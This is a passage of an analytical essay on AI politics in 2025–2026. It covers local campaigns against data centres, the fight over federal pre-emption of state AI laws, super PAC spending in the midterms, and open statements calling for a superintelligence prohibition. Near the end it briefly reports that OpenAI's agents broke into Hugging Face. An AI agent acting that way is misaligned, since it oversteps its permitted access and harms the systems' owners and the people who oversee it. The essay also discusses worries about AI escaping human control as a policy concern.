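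### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Some people who fear extinction welcome these campaigns because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. Companies have usually trained each generation of models on more chips than the last, and the chips need data centres and electricity. If opponents blocked enough data centres, the next generation would arrive later, and governments and safety researchers would have more time to prepare.

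The amount of time depends on how fast capacity grows. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Suppose that it keeps tripling at that pace, and that campaigners hold it a fifth below what it would otherwise have been. Capacity would then reach any given level late by the time it takes to grow by a quarter:

18 × ln(1.25) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 3.7 months

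Holding capacity to half of what it would otherwise have been would gain about 11 months. A few months could be valuable if a treaty were nearly ready, but they would not by themselves make a superintelligence safe.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counts about $286 billion of data-centre projects blocked or delayed since 2025. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned 75 per cent more for 2026, or about $1.1 trillion over the two years. The blocked and delayed projects would be worth about a quarter of that. But the count includes projects that companies may finish later and any they rebuilt elsewhere, so campaigners have probably reduced computing power by far less than that share suggests.

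The most obvious problem with local bans is that companies can build elsewhere. New York had 148 data centres and only six more planned in February 2026, so most American construction was already happening in other states. Relocation also troubles climate groups, since carbon dioxide emitted in Texas warms New York as much as carbon dioxide emitted locally. A national moratorium would stop companies from moving between states, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill also tries to stop them from moving abroad. Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers* explains that the bill would restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. That could work as long as other countries depend on American technology for their best chips, but it would also give them a strong reason to make their own.

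Companies also decide how to use the capacity they already have. A laboratory short of chips might raise prices or limit use of its chatbot and still train its next model on schedule. The public would then bear the shortage, while the research that worries extinction campaigners continued. Better technology also lets companies do more with the same supply. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. That figure covers running models, not training them, but better chips help with both.

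A treaty that limited the computing power in any one training run would aim at the danger more directly. Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips are, and a few big, known data centres might be easier to inspect than hundreds of smaller sites with the same chips, scattered by local opposition. Someone who wants such a treaty could therefore support a national or international limit on computing power and be indifferent to a ban on data centres in one county.

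The campaigns may help more by changing politics than by reducing the number of chips. They have attracted conservatives, whom AI safety groups had struggled to reach. Jason Hausenloy, head of policy at the Center for AI Safety, speaking for himself, told Transformer that both his organisation and Humans First could support a "focus on everyday Americans". President Trump's allies cannot easily dismiss Kremer as a progressive, because she has long been loyal to him. A senator whose voters are furious about a data centre also has a reason to stop treating AI as a subject for specialists, and may listen to other warnings about it.

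### Reasons to keep away

An extinction campaigner who joins the data-centre fight may win without reducing the danger. New York's order, for example, directs officials to consider making developers pay for grid improvements, support new clean energy and contribute to funds for local projects such as childcare. It would also give unions a say in hiring and wages. If developers accept all of this, the neighbours will get lower bills and better jobs, and the state will lift its moratorium. The companies can then train any AI system they choose in the new buildings. A company could also meet every demand Humans First made at the July protests while working towards superintelligence.

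Weak claims about water could also damage a campaigner's credibility. Extinction groups already ask legislators to accept an extraordinary claim. If a group tells a senator that AI is draining the country's rivers, and her staff find that the local data centre would use less water than a few farms, she may wonder what else the group has exaggerated. Campaigners can avoid this by discussing a particular data centre, its water permit and the local water supply. The same advice applies to environmental groups, but one bad figure hurts them less because the public already accepts that pollution exists.

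People who favour fast AI development point to the loan from the Center for AI Safety and accuse Kremer's group, Humans First, of being a front for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety research. Kremer answers that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. The protesters in Kenilworth were also plainly there because of a local data centre. But the group could answer the suspicion more easily if it published the size of its loan, which Kremer declined to give, and named any other funders.

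A few opponents of data centres have turned to violence. Qureshi mentions in his introduction to a podcast interview about "AI populists" that somebody opened fire on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Nobody should hold peaceful campaigners responsible for this. But PauseAI already treats any association with violence as one of the main ways its movement could fail, and it would have little control over who comes to a protest against a data centre.

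### What environmental groups gain and risk

The climate movement needed a new campaign, and data centres provided one. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social justice organisations, closed on 31 December 2025, after the Trump administration attacked environmental rules and public attention turned to the cost of living. Yoder reports that Saul Levin, the network's director of campaigns and politics, moved on to data centres and now runs an online chat for about 350 opponents in 40 states. Evan Sutton, who also connects local campaigners, calls the data-centre campaign "both an important fight and a strategic fight" in Blue Community's *Climate Activists take on Data Centers* (2026). Meetings about electricity bills may introduce climate activists to people who would never attend a meeting about the climate.

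Environmental groups also see data centres as a new excuse for fossil fuels. Naomi Klein, a writer on climate politics, told the AI Now Institute that Canada had built a lot of infrastructure for exporting natural gas, but Asian buyers were less interested than it had hoped. Now, she said, people there talk about building data centres to justify that infrastructure. If she is right, the emissions figures understate data centres' effect on the climate, because a data centre can sustain a gas network that would otherwise have shrunk. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a guide for local campaigns, similarly criticises American states that keep coal plants open for data centres.

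Social Change Lab found that environmental harms moved Britons to act more than any other AI harm, which gives environmental groups another reason to join the campaigns. Pollex urges climate organisations to join whether or not they use AI themselves, because the campaigns bring together people of different classes and races. Established environmental groups still seem to depend on a few enthusiasts to get them involved. Low's *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* found that the first to act were organisations already interested in both technology and the environment, and international branches of environmental groups whose staff cared about technology.

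The best argument against making data centres a priority is that their share of emissions is small. If they will cause about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, a group that spends half its budget on them is neglecting the other 98 per cent. This is a version of the distraction claim, with data centres in place of extinction. Campaigners can answer that it is easier to stop a new building than to close an old power station, and that members recruited this way may stay for other campaigns. Both answers are plausible, and a group could test the second by counting how many of these recruits are still active a year later.

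Their new allies create other difficulties. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives emailed Renee Spaziani, one of the local organisers, because they feared that Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. She went ahead, saying her focus was the data centre. Cooperating on a shared programme is harder than joining a single march, because Kremer opposes the kind of moratorium that more than 230 environmental groups have asked Congress to impose.

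Extinction campaigners would be more reliable supporters of a moratorium because they object to the computers themselves, an objection many environmentalists don't share. A quarter of the people in Pollex's survey use AI at work every day, and some climate groups hope that it will help them or make energy use more efficient. If a company offered to run a new data centre entirely on new wind power, recycle its water and pay for the grid connection, a climate group might reasonably accept. Neighbours might still object to the noise, and extinction campaigners would still object to the computers. An alliance between these groups could therefore survive a campaign against a gas-powered data centre but split over this one, so it would help if members asked each other beforehand what offer they would accept.

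## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Pre-emption is a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject, and its supporters have pursued it for AI in Congress since 2025. Most American AI law comes from the states, so a broad ban on state AI laws threatened protections for children, musicians, workers and consumers, and would also have blocked the first laws on catastrophic risk. Groups that agreed on little else had the same reason to oppose it. Its sponsors responded by offering exceptions to try to satisfy some of these groups while ignoring the rest.

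### The ten-year ban

The House of Representatives passed the ban on 22 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. The bill, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Under the Senate's version, states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the commerce secretary could also use this condition to withhold money from a $42 billion broadband programme.

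Supporters of pre-emption said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. A start-up with five employees would struggle to keep up with fifty states' rules, but the state laws on catastrophic risk apply only to a few of the largest developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act also requires them to publish their safety measures, and they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

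Governors signed both laws later in 2025, after the House vote, and the ban would have stopped the states from enforcing them. Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode, told Qureshi that the laws' direct effect is modest, because many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. She values them because they give large states officials and powers they could use to act quickly if Congress doesn't. On that view, a ten-year ban would have done harm mainly by preventing further laws.

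### A compromise that lasted a day

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and the Democrats were united against the ban, so four Republicans were enough to remove it:

47 + 4 = 51 votes

With only three Republican votes to remove the ban on state AI laws, the vote would have tied and the ban would have stayed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of a few Republicans who objected to the ban. She wanted to protect laws on children's online safety and the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, offered to exempt such laws and shorten the ban to five years. On 30 June, Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn had agreed and dropped her plan to strike the ban from the bill.

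The exemption covered "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety, only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained why this condition would probably defeat the exemption's purpose in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published on the evening the text came out. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could easily call that burden disproportionate, and Tennessee would then lose the law that Blackburn had negotiated to save. A law about companion chatbots would have the same problem.

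R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, saying it simply named a few more kinds of law that the ban would exempt, but acknowledged that critics were still arguing about what the condition meant. Arnold and Bullock make the stronger argument, since a law written for AI will almost always burden AI more than anything else. They also thought companies could sue to stop a state enforcing its laws, so a state might have to spend years in court even if it eventually won.

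Opponents of the deal published their objections within a day, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects more than twenty of them.

| Opponent | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Common Sense Media and the Kids Code Coalition | States could not protect children from AI and social media |
| Songwriters of North America | Songwriters would have too little recourse when AI exploits their work or likeness |
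| International Longshore and Warehouse Union | States could not protect workers from automation |
| AFL-CIO, the main American union federation | Companies could escape claims for fraud, negligence and invasion of privacy |
| American Civil Liberties Union | States could not deal with discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots or data centres |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A loophole left many child-safety laws, and the ELVIS Act, under the ban |

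The AFL-CIO considered the compromise worse than the original. The burden test also applied to common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, including those on negligence. Parents who sue chatbot companies often rely on negligence, so the compromise could have weakened their lawsuits despite the promised protections for children.

None of the statements mentions loss of control or extinction, though some people opposed the ban because they feared human extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote only about children and artists. Cantwell's office chose the statements and presumably wanted ones that would move senators. No state yet had a law on catastrophic risk to defend, either.

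Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 after four in the morning. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", while Cruz blamed "outside interests" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The margin is a poor guide to how close the ban came to passing, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. He claimed his compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to it.

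Many people can claim credit for defeating the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. A group of parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to senators. Megan Garcia, who was then suing Character Technologies over her son's death, warned that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Other Republicans objected because of concerns about deepfakes, jobs or states' rights, according to The Markup (2025).

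### Encode's part in the coalition

Encode works on both children's safety and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Revanur started it at 15 as a network of student volunteers. Encode now describes itself as a small advocacy team and says AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which works on extinction risk, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's Archewell Foundation.

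Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and also backed AB 1064, a California bill on children and companion chatbots that Governor Newsom vetoed. In Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, Encode's Adam Billen cited the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer to argue that AI could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was, and didn't mention superintelligence.

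Parents have supported frontier laws in return. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised a letter urging Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, and some of the parents who signed had lost children. The parents called the bill "minimalist guardrails", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. The version the legislature passed would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill addressed large-scale safety incidents at the biggest developers and would have done little about ordinary companion apps. The parents may have signed because they distrusted the same companies, or because they expected help with their own bills.

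Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against pre-emption. It has an interest in taking credit, and the governors and attorneys general had their own reasons to defend state power. But someone had to bring together groups as different as bereaved mothers and AI safety researchers. Revanur says the members have "very different terminal goals" (they ultimately want different things) and doubts that they would all have found each other without active coordination.

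### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill and with Trump's public backing, but Congress still passed no ban. Thirty-six attorneys general had written to Congress in opposition. They warned of scams, "delusional" chatbot answers that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that California's duties on catastrophic risk were among the laws at stake.

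On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order directs federal officials to put pressure on the states in other ways. The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list lose access to some broadband money. Two advisers must also draft a recommendation for a federal law that would pre-empt state laws.

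That recommendation must not propose to pre-empt lawful state rules on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on how states themselves buy and use AI. Frontier safety is not on the list of exceptions, though officials may add "other topics".

The order's exceptions apply only to its recommendation to Congress. The sections on lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and broadband money contain no exception for child-safety laws. Until Congress passes legislation, child-safety groups therefore can't rely on the order to leave their laws alone.

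The only law the order singles out is Colorado's, on discrimination by algorithms. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also exposed, because they mostly require disclosure. The order directs the commerce secretary to look for laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the communications regulator to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

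### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal law it wanted. States could still hold AI developers to general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and local authorities could still decide where data centres go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). They also should not penalise a developer when somebody else uses its product to break the law, which could rule out state penalties for a company whose model helped a terrorist make a weapon.

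Neil Chilson, a Republican who works on AI policy, told the Associated Press (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026) that the framework looked like an attempt to "build a larger tent". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said it failed to hold companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators". Blackburn called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion.

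In a draft bill that appeared in June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made an offer to a different group, people worried about catastrophe. They proposed to bar states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built, while leaving them free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The offer was substantial because California had not managed to require independent audits.

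The draft treats a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could foreseeably kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or an action the AI takes without meaningful human oversight. This threshold is far below extinction, but the definition would probably exclude a chatbot that contributed to sixty separate suicides.

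The table compares what each proposal would do to three kinds of state law.

| Proposal | Child safety | Data centres | Frontier safety, such as SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Blocked if the law regulates AI | Disputed | Blocked |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Exempt if the burden on AI is not "undue or disproportionate" | Disputed | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025: lawsuits and funding | No exception | No exception | No exception |
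| Executive order, December 2025: recommendation to Congress | Excepted | Mostly excepted | No exception |
| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws survive | Local siting decisions survive | Blocked |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Survives if it concerns use | Probably survives | Frozen for three years, with federal duties instead |

### How an exception divides a coalition

Suppose that Congress takes up a bill that follows the order's recommendation exactly. The exceptions would work in this way:

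1. Without exceptions, the bill threatens every partner's laws, so each partner fights it for its own sake.
2. The sponsors exempt child safety, because few legislators want to vote against parents.
3. Child-safety groups now lose nothing directly if the rest of the bill passes, and any week they spend fighting it is a week taken from their own bills.
4. Senators who objected on behalf of children can vote for the bill and tell their constituents that they protected them.
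5. Groups that want to keep SB 53 have to find their votes among the senators who remain.

Exempting data centres removes another set of opponents in the same way. The result is a ranking of harms, even though nobody has argued that extinction matters less than a child's safety or a town's water. Sponsors make concessions first to the opponents who could lose them the most votes, and laws on catastrophic risk have less public support than laws on child safety or data centres.

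A partner may still have good reasons to refuse. A hastily written exception may not work, as Arnold and Bullock showed. Congress could also repeal it later, when the rest of the coalition has left and may not return to help.

The line between child safety and AI development is also hard to draw. A company might have to retrain its model to comply with a bill like AB 1064, and a court could decide that California was regulating development. The June draft's distinction between use and development raises the same question. Barring states from regulating development could therefore block laws sought by child-safety groups that want companies to build safer chatbots and not merely check users' ages.

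### Did the partners stay?

The organisations kept opposing the ban on state AI laws in June 2025. Only Senator Blackburn accepted a compromise, which she negotiated with Senator Cruz and abandoned after about a day. Common Sense Media complained that the two senators had written the new text without consulting the group, and urged the Senate to reject it. The Kids Code Coalition said that removing the ban entirely was "the only solution that works for kids and families". The songwriters, for whom Cruz had also made an exception, opposed the deal too.

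Most of these groups said that the exception would not protect their own laws, so they could have refused it out of self-interest rather than loyalty. The executive order's clearer exception has not tested their loyalty either, because it only limits what officials may recommend. A real test would be a bill that clearly preserved every state law on children and chatbots but cancelled SB 53.

Revanur said in late May 2026 that supporters of pre-emption had produced nothing that would get any key part of the coalition "to peel". She is hardly neutral, but an organisation that changed sides would probably do so in public, so others could easily correct her if she were wrong. The Obernolte-Trahan draft came out a week later. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's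 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. So the offer of federal audits did not immediately win over all the people it seemed designed for.

Partners sometimes make separate deals. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 and, after the veto, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children, according to a California Assembly analysis. The measure was not about pre-emption, and Common Sense Media had not promised to consult anyone before talking to OpenAI. But the joint proposal shows that a child-safety group may accept a company as a partner if it offers enough protection for children. A group that considers the company's research a threat to humanity would find such a partnership much harder to accept.

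### The super PACs

The same dispute divided the AI industry's money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future has money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. A key disagreement between such committees is whether federal rules should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

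Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to the associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). For a parent who works with Public First, it matters that much of this support comes from a company that builds frontier AI and would have to obey the rules it favours. Neither network wants the industry to stop, so someone campaigning for a pause or against data centres would disagree with both.

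The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which makes it hard to attribute his defeat to industry money. The result also doesn't show that voters disliked his law, since they may have chosen between the candidates on other grounds.

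The race may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Both networks then largely avoided close general elections. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Federal spending reports show which candidate an advertisement supported and how much it cost, but not whether it was about children, jobs or extinction. They therefore don't show whether Public First campaigned on harms other than the one its donors fear most. Some of its candidates' statements suggest a mixture of concerns. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, promised to regulate chatbots and to set technical standards for generative AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.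 Leading the Future's candidates talked about children too. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

The legislative campaigns are clearer evidence that groups worried about catastrophe use children's safety as a public argument. Encode used it to support AB 1064, and Americans for Responsible Innovation used it to oppose the Blackburn-Cruz deal. Laws protecting children were at stake in both cases, so the argument was relevant as well as popular.

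### The November results

Both networks claimed success. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 won, with two races still uncalled at the time of the count. Leading the Future's rate is higher, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 of the 48 had a 97 per cent chance of winning anyway and the other eight had an even chance:

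40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 ≈ 43 wins

A group could therefore match that record without changing any result. Close races are better evidence of influence. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Her figures combine the two industries, and crypto spent more. They also reflect a very good year for Democrats, who won both houses of Congress. An industry that mostly backed Republicans in close races would have lost many of them regardless of what voters thought about AI.

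Voters seemed to care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the answers don't show whether voters were worried about utility bills or superintelligence. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) both attribute several Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres.

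Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that the AI they are creating risks human extinction. He used the warning as evidence against the rich and powerful, and most voters may hear it that way. To find out whether any AI issue changed votes, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who didn't.

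Campaign spending doesn't guarantee the winning candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

### From blocking a law to passing one

In the new Congress, Trahan may try to avoid the problem of exceptions. According to Lau and colleagues, she is revising the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only less strict state laws. If this minimum standard worked as intended, California could keep any part of SB 53 that went further, and no partner would have to give up a law to save another's. Courts might still struggle to decide which of two laws is stricter when one requires an audit and the other requires faster reports.

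Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto whatever passes. Republicans who support pre-emption can ask for stronger pre-emption in return for their votes, again with an exception for children.

The coalition has so far only had to agree on what to oppose, and a songwriter and an AI safety researcher could reject the same ban without discussing what they wanted instead. To pass a federal law, the coalition's members would have to agree on what it should contain and what they would give up. If four Republican senators offered strong federal rules on children's chatbots in exchange for cancelling the state laws on frontier AI, parents' groups would have to decide whether to accept. Encode would find the choice especially hard, because it has promised to work on both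 issues.

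## Open statements written for a broad coalition, 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and July 2026, campaigners and AI company employees published three open statements worded so that people with very different fears could sign them. Extinction comes last in one statement's list of concerns and does not appear in the other two.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Pacing the Frontier |
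|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 71,390 signatures, many from the public | 908 people and 313 organisations | 1,134 AI company employees on the first day |
| Demand | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Tools for slowing automated AI development |
| Extinction | Last in the list of concerns | Absent | Absent |
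| Children | Absent | Several principles | Absent |
| Climate, energy and water | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### One demand, several reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Its preamble lists the concerns behind this demand: people could become economically obsolete and lose power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security could suffer; and there is "even potential human extinction". Someone who finds extinction far-fetched therefore has several other reasons to sign.

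Many people from outside AI safety signed the 2025 call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the first signatories. The statement has since collected more than twice as many signatures as the institute's 2023 letter. About 5,000 came through a petition by Ekō, a corporate-responsibility campaign. Its director puts its membership at 23 million, so about one member in 4,600 signed, though Ekō may not have asked all of them.

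The signatories give widely varying reasons in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; dated after the launch). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would imitate humans, "groom our kids" and sell advertising, and said this was what companies meant by superintelligence. The term has a different meaning in the statement, and the prohibition would not affect today's chatbots. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary.

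Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, did sign because of the risk of extinction. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written for the defence think tank RUSI, he adds that superintelligence would strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban it at home first, then build a coalition of states.

Browne's ban is stronger than the measure described by Stuart Russell, another signatory. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the second condition, strong public support, which a company would still need after satisfying every scientist. The statement does not explain who would judge either condition or how much support counts as strong.

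The institute defines superintelligence differently in its statement and its press release. In the statement, it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it means AI that can outperform them at "most". A ban on developing it would therefore cover a system that beat every human at four-fifths of such tasks under the press release's definition, but not under the statement's. Supporters can leave the choice of definition to legislators.

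The institute also overstated its evidence of public support. Max Tegmark, its president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll he relied on, 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and a large majority, 64 per cent, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. At least 31 per cent therefore supported neither position, and some of them may want ordinary regulation or have no opinion.

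### Thirty-three principles

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a broader statement. None of them knew who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). The listed participants include Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's death; Nate Soares of MIRI; Holly Elmore of PauseAI US; and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

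The institute deliberately left out the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, had noticed that corporate interests came to dominate such meetings through their size and money. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI business, has nevertheless signed the resulting statement.

One of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. The declaration gives children much more space than the October statement did. Companies would have to test before release whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and could not deprive children of experiences they need to develop. Executives could face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

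Nguyen reports that at least 94 per cent of those present approved each position. That is remarkable for a group that included both trade unionists and supporters of President Trump, but many of the principles are easy to approve, such as that AI should be transparent, accountable and reliable. Signatories to the New Orleans text also agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so an organisation can sign while disliking some of them.

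The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, used that freedom to publish a supplementary statement. The statement supports the declaration's spirit and five main headings and adds eight demands, including collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research. It warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and does not mention superintelligence. Nguyen's article carries a correction because the Future of Life Institute had wrongly listed the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory.

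Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic from AI ethics, did sign the declaration, according to the list of signatories in Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Whittaker co-founded AI Now and thinks concentrated power is the real problem. An entire section of the declaration concerns concentrated power, so she could sign without changing her mind about extinction. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, went further in his biography for the New Orleans meeting, calling the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

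No organisation devoted mainly to the environment appears on the list of participants, although more than 230 environmental groups had asked Congress for a data-centre moratorium only a month earlier. The institute may not have thought to invite them, or they may have declined. It may also have wanted to avoid an argument, since a moratorium would be awkward for unions whose members build data centres and for conservatives who dislike climate policy. None of the 33 principles covers emissions, electricity or water.

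A coalition of left and right could have avoided this omission. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a Humans First meeting in New York that drew both Trump supporters and progressive environmentalists. One of its organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had attended the New Orleans meeting for the Center for AI Safety. He opened by saying that AI is "not a problem of the future", an unusual start for someone from an organisation best known for warning about extinction.

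Child-safety groups can also find partners among AI companies. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and several child-protection organisations signed a declaration at the Vatican, *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Fondazione Child and the Child Dignity Alliance, and so did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A company can endorse the dignity of children without giving up any research, but OpenAI could hardly sign a prohibition on the technology it wants to build. A child-safety group that refused to sign alongside companies would lose the cooperation of the businesses whose products it most wants to change.

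### A letter from inside the companies

The employees' letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The letter does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

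By the end of the day, 533 of the signatories were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. One estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed and 2 per cent of Google's. Many of the others may not have seen the letter, so they did not necessarily refuse to sign.

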